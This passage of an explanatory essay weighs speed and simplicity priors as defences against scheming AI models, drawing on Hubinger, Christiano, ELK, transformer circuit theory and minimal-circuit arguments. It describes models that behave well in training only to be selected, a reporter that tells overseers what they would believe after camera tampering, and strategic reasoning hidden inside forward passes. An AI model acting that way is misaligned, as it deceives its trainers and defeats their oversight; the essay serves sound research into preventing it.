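With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, the faster program checks only 5,000 pairs. Under Kt, this saves 6.6 bits, probably less than the extra rule adds. If each check takes ten steps, a linear penalty of 0.0002 bits per step makes the saving almost 1,000 bits, and the rule could easily be shorter than that. The mildest penalty that puts A ahead of S would then also select the program that fails after training. A program that kept re-sorting the spheres by position could be both fast and correct,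 but re-sorting takes extra steps and has no benefit in training.

### Better data and held-out tests

Hubinger defends speed priors by replying that varied data and a mixture of speed and simplicity would limit the damage. Even in the original example, a preference for small circuits should favour a program that handles collisions at new positions within a local region. If the training data include enough mixing, the neighbours-only program makes mistakes and is ruled out, whatever the speed penalty. Hubinger also thinks it unfair to compare speed priors with Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute.

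More data also make tables longer. With 100,000 training inputs instead of 10,000, the speed penalty would have to reach almost 10 bits per step before the table overtook A. But data rule out a shortcut only if they include a case where it fails, so the trainers have to think of that case or find it by luck.

Colognese suggests in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* that trainers could test programs on several other sets of inputs and reject those that don't generalise. A reader answered that most of the programs that pass would be the same tables with just enough extra entries to pass. In the example above, 1,000 test questions add 100,000 bits to the table and raise the speed penalty at which it overtakes A from 0.9 to 1.0 bits per step. A test used to select programs works like more training data and helps only in proportion to its size.

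### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether a speed penalty could select the honest one of two programs. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The system might choose actions that tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone.

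Trainers can check the reporter's answers only in situations that people understand, and two very different reporters do equally well there. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. The human simulator needs no hidden goal, so it isn't a scheming model. But trainers again have to choose between programs that perform equally well, and Christiano and colleagues expect a solution to carry over to deceptive models.

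A penalty on length doesn't reliably favour the translator, because the translator's length can grow with the predictor. The translator has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, and if the predictor tracks atoms or fields, a rule for counting the people in a room might be very long. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which the translator doesn't need, but the simulator's length depends only on that model.

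Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about a penalty on time. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up the answer. The translator's advantage might disappear if the predictor had 10^13 variables to look through. However, perfect reasoning is impossible in practice, since it would require feats such as reading an encrypted message without the key. The simulator can only do its best, and doing better takes more computation. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this benefit may increase as predictors get larger.

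The argument fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer perfectly with a fixed amount of work. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because the simulator and the translator could both fail on an encrypted message. Translation would also have to save more time relative to its length than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a dataset that meets these conditions. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the winning reporter contains the translator.

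Hubinger objects that a time penalty can't achieve this alone, because a strong enough one selects a reporter that has memorised the training answers. Adding a length penalty discourages memorisation but also penalises the translator. Suppose the simulator is 200,000 bits long, and the translator is a million bits longer but saves a billion steps per question. The translator scores better than the simulator once the time penalty is above 0.001 bits per step. But a table of 10,000 training answers at 100 bits each is only a million bits long. It is both shorter and faster than the translator, so no mixture of the two penalties would select the translator unless the trainers had more data.

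The translator can also be both longer and slower than the simulator. In an example based on the Game of Life, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator must store each object's pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only rules for how objects behave, so both grow more slowly.

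Penalizing computation time can itself favor shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty that also counts the predictor's computation up to the point where the reporter can answer. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show an untouched diamond, then steals it. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, a reporter could stop and answer that the diamond is safe, because people will always believe it is. Stopping once the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so takes less time than waiting to learn whether it is actually safe. The reporter performs well in training as long as the diamond is safe whenever people think it is.

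Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this reporter is also much simpler and faster than the translator.

### Physics as a test of priors

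One reader of *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* thought that preventing deception with a speed prior must make generalisation worse. The reader reasoned that simple hypotheses generalise because the world is biased towards simplicity, so any other prior predicts less well. Another reader replied that a careful argument would also have to explain why speed priors work in theory. Physics provides some evidence, because simplicity priors and speed priors favour different kinds of laws.

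Schmidhuber assumes that the speed prior determines which program computes the universe. Several predictions follow:

- The universe will not get many times older than it is now. Lasting 2^n times as long takes about 2^n times as much computation, so the probability is at most 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for a universe a thousand times as old.
- Apparent randomness, as in radioactive decay, comes from a fast program whose output only looks random. The digits of π are like this.
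- Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take exponentially growing resources.

In *Speed Prior*, a lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber limits the last prediction to general-purpose machines that could break codes, and accepts that devices for simulating quantum systems may work. A large, reliable quantum computer would therefore be evidence against this use of the speed prior. The prediction about randomness is harder to test because no fixed period of searching for the hidden program could refute it, although finding the program would confirm it. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2003 that there was no evidence for such a program, and suggested this was because few people had looked.

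Hubinger thinks modern physics favours simplicity. The equations of the standard model, which describes the known particles, fit on a page, but quantum mechanics is slow to simulate. A general state of 300 particles with two possible values each takes 2^300 (about 10^90) numbers to write down. Physicists know approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, yet Hubinger sees no evidence that nature ever uses them.

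Even a logarithmic penalty is large when running time is exponential. Under Kt, directly simulating those 300 particles adds about 300 bits, and simulating the more than 10^18 atoms in a grain of sand could add more than 10^18 bits. M adds no bits for running time in either case. However, this evidence concerns the program that generates the universe, while a learner needs a program that predicts its data. If a fast approximation makes the same predictions, a speed prior can favour it without predicting any worse.

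Hubinger replies for the other side that fundamental physics may be a poor guide to larger things. Running fast tends to save energy, so a speed prior might suit anything that evolution or engineers have selected for efficiency. The human brain has a huge memory but takes serial steps slowly, so it can store a fact more easily than work through a long calculation. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* adds that capable models are very unlikely to reason about everyday tasks from basic physics. Schmidhuber's lecture makes a similar point about computer files, most of which take microseconds to compute and very few of which take days.

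This reply seems right about what models mostly have to predict, but it leaves open how harsh the penalty should be. It also fits some measures of speed better than others. A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* described the brain as surprisingly shallow but very wide, because neurons fire slowly yet people respond quickly. That supports a preference for low circuit depth, which doesn't necessarily penalise strategic reasoning that runs in parallel with the task.

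### Is there a penalty in between?

For A to rank first, the penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh S's shorter goal and weak enough that no faster program with poor generalisation overtakes A. Write ℓ for length and t for running time, and suppose that each step adds c bits. A then ranks above both S and a shortcut Q, a program longer and faster than A, if

(ℓ_A − ℓ_S) / (t_S − t_A) < c < (ℓ_Q − ℓ_A) / (t_A − t_Q)

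The left-hand side is 0.0002 in the running example. If Q is the table, the right-hand side is about 0.9, which leaves a wide range of values for c. But suppose a shortcut like the neighbours-only rule takes 100 bits more than A and runs ten times as fast. The right-hand side is then about 0.00011, so no value of c satisfies both conditions. As the penalty rises, the learner switches directly from S to the shortcut at about 0.00013 bits per step and never selects A.

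No theorem guarantees that a suitable range exists. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt predicts well when the data come from an efficient source, but its penalty is far too mild to put A ahead of S. Hubinger notes that many arguments for speed priors begin with "there exists a speed prior such that", which doesn't show how to find that prior. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests using current models to measure how long a search takes to rediscover a fact. That could help with the lower limit, but the upper limit depends on every shortcut that the training data don't rule out.

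## What the measures mean for a neural network

The priors described so far compare programs and circuits of every length, speed and size. Engineers usually fix a neural network's number of layers and their width before training, and training only adjusts the parameters. In a dense network, every parameter takes part in the arithmetic on every input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A dense network with a trillion parameters therefore does about two trillion operations per token, whatever function it computes.

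If A and S are two settings of this network's parameters, they take the same time on every input, during training and afterwards. S no longer takes 200,000 more steps than A, so no penalty on running time can favor A. The two settings also have the same literal length, since each takes 16 trillion bits to write down at 16 bits per parameter.

| Formal measure | Counterpart in a dense network | What can still differ between two functions |
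|---|---|---|
| Running time | operations per pass | nothing |
| Circuit depth | number of layers | how many layers the function needs in sequence |
| Circuit size | number of parameters | how many parameters the function needs |
| Description length | bits to store the parameters | how precisely training must set them |

A pass is one run of the network from input to output.

### What remains of the speed penalty

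Training does not directly penalize extra reasoning within a single forward pass, because a layer takes the same time to run whether or not it does anything useful. Extra reasoning can only count against a model indirectly, by using up layers or parameters that the task needs.

The number of layers works like the cap in time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a network has 100 layers, the task needs 60 of them in sequence, and S needs 30 more beforehand to decide to comply. S needs 90 layers in total, so it fits, and A gains nothing by needing only 60. If the task needs 80 layers, S would need 110 and couldn't match A's outputs unless it decided in parallel with doing the task.

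A network has a limited number of parameters, and those that S uses for strategy can't improve its performance on anything else. Carlsmith's comparison of percentages relies on this reasoning. But S performs worse as a result only if the network is short of parameters. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. This penalizes large parameter values but doesn't penalize long chains of reasoning.

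Repeated steps also use more parameters. A reader of Hubinger's 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that each weight in a simple feedforward network acts only once per pass, so a loop of ten iterations needs ten sets of weights. Training has to learn each set separately, because it adjusts each weight without regard to how the others are changing. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, and no layer's output returns to that layer within the pass. Under M, by contrast, S can repeat its planning without penalty.

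### How much a fixed number of layers can do

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out what a transformer can compute in one pass. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth stays constant as the input grows. Each gate in these circuits can read any number of inputs, and some gates compute the majority of their inputs. Ordinary logic circuits use two-input gates, which need a depth of order log n to compute the majority of n bits, so by that measure TC⁰ circuits are shallow but not constant-depth.

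Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it stores each number with order log n bits for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that such proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then join the circuits together. The circuits include majority gates because attention, the operation by which each token collects information from others, involves averaging up to n numbers. The total depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than real networks use.

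If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer of this kind can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether the two classes are equal as an open question in August 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale, because doing so much of the computation at once keeps it shallow.

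This theorem does little to rule out scheming. It concerns problems that need more sequential work as the input grows, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might solve even these problems easily when the input is short. The reasoning from a hidden goal to good behaviour does not have to get longer as the input does. Carlsmith roughly estimated that it takes ten serial steps, which a network with a hundred layers could perform. The theorem is more likely to rule out a detailed step-by-step simulation of the trainers.

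A small increase in depth can also expand what a transformer can compute. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that repeat a block of layers about log₂ n times for an input of length n. These can recognise any regular language and determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can do neither for inputs of every length, and making it wider instead would require its width to grow faster than any polynomial in n. An earlier construction for regular languages combined the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then in fours and so on, much as a fast adder handles carries. Merrill and Sabharwal's version uses the same weights for all input lengths.

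They calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and graphs of 128 points, and 80 layers for about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Four extra layers double the length of string a transformer can handle, and two extra layers double the size of graph. Following a path through a million points one link at a time could take almost a million steps, but by this formula fewer than 60 layers can establish that the path exists. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many steps of reasoning fit in a pass. If strategic reasoning can be split up in the same way, the cap on depth hardly restricts it.

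### Written reasoning makes running time vary

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each token takes another pass, which can use all the earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem doesn't cover chain of thought. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes order log n tokens still solves only problems in TC⁰. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, and with no limit they can simulate any Turing machine.

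To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes a token for each step, recording the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. It then finds the symbol now under the head as follows:

1. Add up all the head's moves to get its current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a result that a two-layer transformer can compute anything a polynomial-size circuit can, if it may write polynomially many tokens. The cap on layers then limits only the reasoning between one token and the next.

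Transformers can also provably solve more problems with more tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that for any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve some problem with order r(n)^(1+ε) tokens that they can't solve with order r(n). They start from two known simulations. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with order t tokens, and a Turing machine can imitate t tokens in roughly t² steps, because each token may depend on all the earlier ones. Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time, so transformers must be able to solve more problems when given enough extra tokens. This argument alone proves that only for an increase from t to t⁹ tokens.

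To show that a smaller increase in tokens also adds power, Le and colleagues suppose that going from r to r^(1+ε) tokens adds nothing. Padding an input with filler symbols makes a given number of tokens smaller relative to the input's length, and they use this to show that going from r^(1+ε) to r^(1+2ε) would add nothing either. Repeating the argument would eventually imply that even the larger increase covered by the simple argument adds nothing, which contradicts that argument's result.

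The formal speed penalties apply again when a model writes out its reasoning. Suppose A writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and S writes 1,200 because it spells out its strategy. If every token takes equally long, Kt again adds 0.26 bits to S's score relative to A's, and a linear penalty favors A if it exceeds 0.2 bits per token. But training applies such a penalty only if the trainers build one in, for example by rewarding short answers. S can also avoid the penalty by reasoning about strategy within the forward passes it already makes.

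A network can also add serial steps by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing any tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. A penalty on iterations would count this reasoning, unlike a penalty on written tokens.

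### The prior at random initialization

Since literal lengths are equal, a simplicity prior over networks has to be based on something other than length. One option is to define the prior probability of a function as the chance that the network computes it with randomly initialized parameters, before any training. A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that this prior matters most, and that priors over programs give poor intuitions about large networks.

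Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior for a ten-layer network with seven input bits and one output bit. Each possible function is a table of 128 zeros and ones. In 100 million random draws, the probability of a function fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

Here K(f) is an estimate of the table's complexity from Lempel-Ziv compression, which finds repeated patterns. The number of tables with complexity K grows like 2^K, which offsets the lower probability of each complex table, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as a complex one.

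When Mingard and colleagues made the starting parameters larger, a function's probability fell less steeply with its complexity. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that nearly all draws were complex. After training on 64 of the 128 table entries, the network with larger starting parameters predicted the rest of a simple table much worse than the original network did. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 tables fitting the training data did no better than chance. The trained networks' results also matched those calculated from the prior using Bayes' theorem, so at this scale training largely preserved the prior.

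This is the best evidence that each extra bit roughly halves a hypothesis's probability, a premise the simplicity argument for scheming needs. But these bits measure patterns in a table of outputs, not the length of a program. A table with no visible repetition is nearly random by the Lempel-Ziv measure, even if a short program computed it in a million steps. S's 40-bit lead comes from this kind of program, which is short but does a lot of computation. If S behaves differently from A outside training, that difference could even make its table look more complex.

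This prior doesn't directly depend on running time. Two networks that give the same answers count as the same function, even if one uses a longer chain of reasoning. In Mingard and colleagues' image experiments, adding layers weakened the preference for simple functions rather than penalising extra steps, and it made the networks generalise worse. Mingard and colleagues expect preferences introduced by the training algorithm to matter too for models such as GPT-4.

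*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the influence of the starting parameters lasts. The researchers trained image classifiers from starting parameters of different sizes, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in many small steps. With a low learning rate, all the networks got at least 99.5 percent of the training images right, but their accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 to 58.6 percent as the starting parameters grew. Training for 5,000 rounds instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, which adapts the size of each step, the gap was 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned version of gradient descent it was zero.

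Well-tuned training therefore removes at least part of the effect of the starting parameters. It may not remove the preference for simple functions, since a preference common to every starting size would also leave no gap between them. But we can't assume that a prior measured before training determines whether training produces A or S.

### Description length as precision

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define a description length for networks. The length of a hypothesis is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same predictions as the hypothesis. A hypothesis that tolerates imprecise parameters takes up a large share, so it has a short description. Similarly, the prior at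 initialization gives a function f a probability equal to the share of random parameter settings that compute it.

As the allowed error ε shrinks, the volume of parameter space within that error shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n independent data points from a distribution the network can represent, a code exists whose excess length over the best possible code is

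λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is a whole number that also depends on the geometry of the parameter space.

A toy model with two parameters shows what λ measures. If the error is w₁² + w₂², the settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is only w₁², then w₂ can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a million data points, the main term is about 20 bits for the disc and 10 for the strip.

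Under this measure, S's advantage in bits can grow with the amount of data, because more data require more precise parameters. If S's λ is lower than A's by 2, the main term puts S ahead by about 40 bits after a million data points and about 60 after a billion.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher λ were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of how much information a network holds, but it doesn't show that training selects the network with the lowest λ, which the argument for scheming would need.

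The formula has no term for time, but time can affect λ through the parameters. Within one forward pass, an extra reasoning step generally needs its own weights, and λ rises if training must set them precisely. In that case, λ increases with serial reasoning much as circuit size increases with each added gate. If the model writes its reasoning out, however, the same weights process every token, so a thousand extra tokens of strategic reasoning need not raise λ.

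### Description length with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues include time explicitly. They consider an observer that may only use programs able to do two things within T steps: draw samples from a distribution, and compute the probability of any given string. For data X, the observer chooses the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E denotes the average over X. The length of the winning program is called the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term measures what looks random to the observer.

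The output of a pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Levin complexity. The output has low Kt, but if one-way functions exist, a polynomial-time observer without the seed sees almost nothing but random bits, with hardly any structure to learn.

A tighter time limit can also increase the amount there is to learn. An observer with unlimited time can predict the Game of Life by running its short rule, but one with less time has to learn which objects appear and how they move, which takes a longer program.

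Epiplexity only caps running time, so if A and S both finish within T steps, S isn't penalized for its extra steps. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks within a compute budget. They count about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each test token, so two networks with the same shape and the same amount of data use the same budget, whatever they compute. Epiplexity is meant for comparing datasets, not for predicting which of two equally good networks training will produce.

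### Double descent

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* uses experiments on network size to argue that selecting for speed harms generalisation. As a network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network first fits all its training data. Larger networks take more computation to run, so Hubinger treats size as a measure of speed. The fastest network that fits the training data is then the smallest one that does, which is the size where error on new data peaks.

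In an earlier post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger explains the peak by how many parameter settings fit the data. At the threshold, perhaps only one realistic setting does, so training produces that one, however badly it generalises. A larger network has many settings that fit, and training can end up with one that its inductive biases favour. *Inductive biases stick around* concludes that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones, in that they contain less essential information despite having more parameters.

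A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that these experiments vary the width of the network, not its depth. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), for example, marks the threshold at a particular model width. Doubling the width of fully connected layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters and operations, but the number of layers stays the same. With enough parallel hardware, the wider network takes about as long to run. Such experiments therefore provide evidence about circuit size or total computation, but little about circuit depth.

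Hubinger gives a similar reply to the argument in his own post. Scaling studies have found that networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so strongly preferring low depth might do little harm. Defending speed priors this way means giving up those based on circuit size or average running time. The defense also relies on overall performance, while Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 results suggest that extra width is a very poor substitute for missing layers on long sequential problems.

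The evidence is weaker than it looks even as an argument about size. The threshold is the smallest size at which training fits the data, but a smaller circuit that training can't find might fit it too. Wrong labels in the training data also make the peak much higher, and the 2022 experiment used 20 percent noisy labels. A hypothesis that must reproduce every label has to encode the wrong ones, whether it is chosen for being short or for being fast.

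Later work suggests that double descent is not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that it also occurs in linear models and random forests, and attributes it to a preference for simple solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear regression and some other tractable models, but still lack a complete theory.

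The peak may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, and that it should disappear with suitable regularization, such as stopping training early. Double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. A reader of *Inductive biases stick around* had earlier made the same point about early stopping, and added that performance then improves steadily as models get larger. If so, choosing a smaller network would still make predictions worse, but gradually, with no peak in error.

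## Can the smallest circuit for a task be deceptive?

Theorists have also asked about the smallest circuit that exists for a task, whether or not anyone could find it, whereas double descent concerns networks that training can find. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether such a circuit could be a "daemon", meaning an optimizer with its own goals that solves the task only because doing so happens to serve them. A scheming model is a daemon that performs well in order to be selected. His example task is predicting one person's behaviour to a given accuracy.

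Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task is never a daemon. If a daemon goes through a complicated argument to decide whether it should predict well, we could replace the argument with the answer "yes". The new circuit has fewer gates, and it can't later decide to stop predicting well. In another version of the intuition, a daemon that predicts accurately must compute the predictions somewhere, so it contains a smaller circuit for the same task.

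This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because "daemon" has no exact definition. One reader considered defining a daemon as any circuit that optimizes more than the task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent that makes random errors. The smallest circuit that is accurate enough leaves out the errors, because storing them takes gates. It therefore pursues the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does, so it would wrongly count as a daemon under this definition.

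Another difficulty is that cryptography could scramble a daemon's parts so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can separate the useful work from the rest. This would obstruct the natural proof, which would show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show this without giving an efficient way to build it.

Christiano valued the question as a clear test case for harder problems. He did not think it mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity.

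### A circuit that searches for its policy

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, because the deceptive reasoning may not exist until the circuit runs. Suppose a circuit receives some labelled images and has to label a new one. The labels mean something different each time, so the circuit must learn from the examples. It could search for a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) that fits the examples, then run that policy on the new image. Researchers call this meta-learning, because training produces something that itself learns.

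The argument makes two assumptions:

- For some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on the whole set searches for a policy and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger concludes that there is a single natural task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

Christiano's way of shrinking a daemon fails on this circuit. The search found a policy that reasons about whether to comply, and the gates that run this policy also run every other policy the search might find. Removing those gates would ruin the circuit's performance on the other tasks. We could add a rule that recognises the bad task and runs a stored honest policy instead, but this would only add gates, because the circuit would still need its search for everything else.

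Hubinger notes that the circuit in a sense does what it should, since it looks for a policy that solves the problem and then runs that policy. On some inputs, the easiest policy to find may be deceptive, even if the circuit as a whole has no hidden goal.

### Merging the tasks into one

The formal part of the argument treats each task as a Markov decision process. An agent sees a state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Write V_T(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect on task T. The proof then runs as follows:

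1. Take N tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value over them is at least B.
2. Assume that π_learn searches for a policy and runs it, and that on one task, T_bad, it finds and runs a deceptive policy.
3. Build a merged task T\* that contains the states of all N tasks. It begins by choosing one task at random, each with probability 1/N, and then follows that task's rules without ever moving to another task.
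4. For every policy π, the value on the merged task is then the average over the original tasks:

V_T\*(π) = (1/N) × Σ V_T(π)

5. A circuit therefore reaches B on the merged task exactly when it reaches an average of B on the original tasks. The smallest such circuit is π_learn in both cases.
6. The merged task includes the states of T_bad, so its smallest circuit is deceptive.

If several circuits tie for smallest, the same ones tie in both problems.

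The proof doesn't require π_learn to do well on T_bad. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and there are 1,000 tasks, complete failure on one of them lowers the average by at most 0.001. A policy can also be deceptive without lowering the value, because Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in any state, including states the agent never reaches, where its behaviour doesn't affect the value.

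### What the proof does not use

One reader pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception. We could replace "deceptive" with "outputs a prime number" and every step would still hold. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It requires only that the circuit be the smallest for a set of tasks and behave deceptively on one of them.

The reader therefore restated the result as an equivalence between two open questions: whether the smallest circuit for some set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, and whether the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive. Hubinger's construction shows that a "yes" to the first implies a "yes" to the second. The converse is trivial because a set can contain just one task.

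Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general, but replied that the assumptions might be less believable for other properties. The discussion of search is meant to explain how the smallest circuit for a set of tasks could come to behave deceptively. That seems a fair defence, but it means that all the evidence for deception comes from the two assumptions and none from the merging step.

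The word "natural" also matters. If a task requires deception, such as bluffing well at poker, its smallest circuit is trivially deceptive. Hubinger's claim is interesting only for tasks that an honest policy could perform just as well.

Both assumptions must also hold for the same set of tasks. Hubinger suggests starting with tasks that the smallest circuit solves by searching, then adding one on which the search goes wrong. But adding a task can change which circuit is smallest, so the first assumption must also hold for the larger set. The search must also range over policies complex enough to work out that performing well on the examples will get them selected. A circuit that learns by fitting a straight line to the examples can only return a line, so it could not find a scheming policy.

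### A fast search can find a slow policy

Even if the fastest policy for every task is honest, the fastest search for a policy may produce a different one. Hubinger's argument depends on this possibility. A penalty on the whole circuit counts the gates that search for the policy as well as those that run it, and a slower policy may be much easier to find.

Suppose the circuit in the running example uses Levin search, which takes about 2^|p| × t steps to find a program p that runs for t steps. S is 40 bits shorter than A and takes 1.2 times as long to run, so finding A takes about 2^40/1.2, or 900 billion, times as long as finding S. A saves 200,000 steps per use, so continuing the search until it reaches A would save time overall only if the circuit then ran A more than 5 trillion times. That holds even if S is only a few bits long, and each further bit in S's length doubles the number of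 runs needed.

Testing programs one by one takes far too long for any policy of realistic length, so a circuit small enough to be interesting would need a cleverer search, which might not favour short programs as strongly. Hubinger expects some preference for simplicity because a learner has to generalise from the examples it receives. If real-world data mostly follow simple rules, a fast learner must favour simple policies to do well. The safety of the smallest circuit then depends on whether simple policies scheme, which is also the question in dispute over simplicity priors.

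In a circuit, the inner search also gains little from favoring fast policies. If the circuit already needs enough gates to run a policy for 1,200,000 steps on one task, finding a policy that takes only 1,000,000 steps on another doesn't reduce the number of gates.

### Why not store the policies?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised new work in a newsletter, doubted the first assumption. If we expect the smallest or fastest solution to drop deceptive reasoning because it drops all unnecessary computation, we should also expect it to drop search when the program already contains the result. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. For a set of tasks, a program could run a series of tests to identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

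Shah also compared meta-learning with a giant lookup table. If a task has no randomness, the table needs to store only the best sequence of actions, so a 100-step task takes a list of 100 actions. If each step has two possible random outcomes, there can be 2^100 histories, and the table may become too large to be fast. Even then, Shah thought a program might combine smaller tables built from higher-level concepts, and that these might be enough to avoid deception.

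Hubinger replied that a giant table would be too large to be the smallest circuit. For running time alone, Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. No table can hold the answers for infinitely many such functions, and something like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, is probably the fastest general method. Even for a large finite set, finding the right entry in the table could take a long time.

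Shah accepted that a table fails on infinitely many inputs, but noted that any real system faces only finitely many. Shah also withdrew an earlier claim that the smallest circuit and the fastest program are much the same. The remaining disagreement was about what replaces the table. Shah expected a collection of very good rules of thumb that solve the problem directly, because a general search for the best score on a fixed objective seems very inefficient whenever the inputs have some structure.

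*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* says in a footnote that the smallest circuit for a few tasks probably looks like a table of stored policies. The table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm can handle each new task with the same gates. Suppose the examples reveal a hidden rule, a stored policy for each possible rule takes a million gates, and a circuit that learns the rule takes a trillion. Storing the policies takes fewer gates if there are fewer than a million possible rules. If specifying the rule takes 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible rules, and storing a policy for each takes about 10^18 gates. Policies for similar rules could share many gates, so storing them might still take fewer gates than learning at well over a million rules.

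Christiano largely agreed with Shah that looking up single entries in a table is always faster than meta-learning, although the program still needs time to read the input and write the answer. The first assumption is therefore doubtful for the fastest program but much more plausible for the smallest circuit, which has to contain the whole table.

This is even more plausible under Levin complexity. A table of a million 1,000-bit policies takes a billion bits. A 100,000-bit program that could find the same policies by searching would rank far above the table, even if it ran 10^30 times as long, because the extra time adds only about 100 bits to its complexity.

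A 2021 follow-up post, written under Hubinger's mentorship, uses this kind of comparison to defend the first assumption. It estimates that the table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while a meta-learner's length grows only with the logarithm of that number. Looking up an entry and learning a task take similar time in the limit, so a speed prior that also penalizes length would favour the learner. According to the post, however, a compressed table might grow just as slowly, which would leave the question open.

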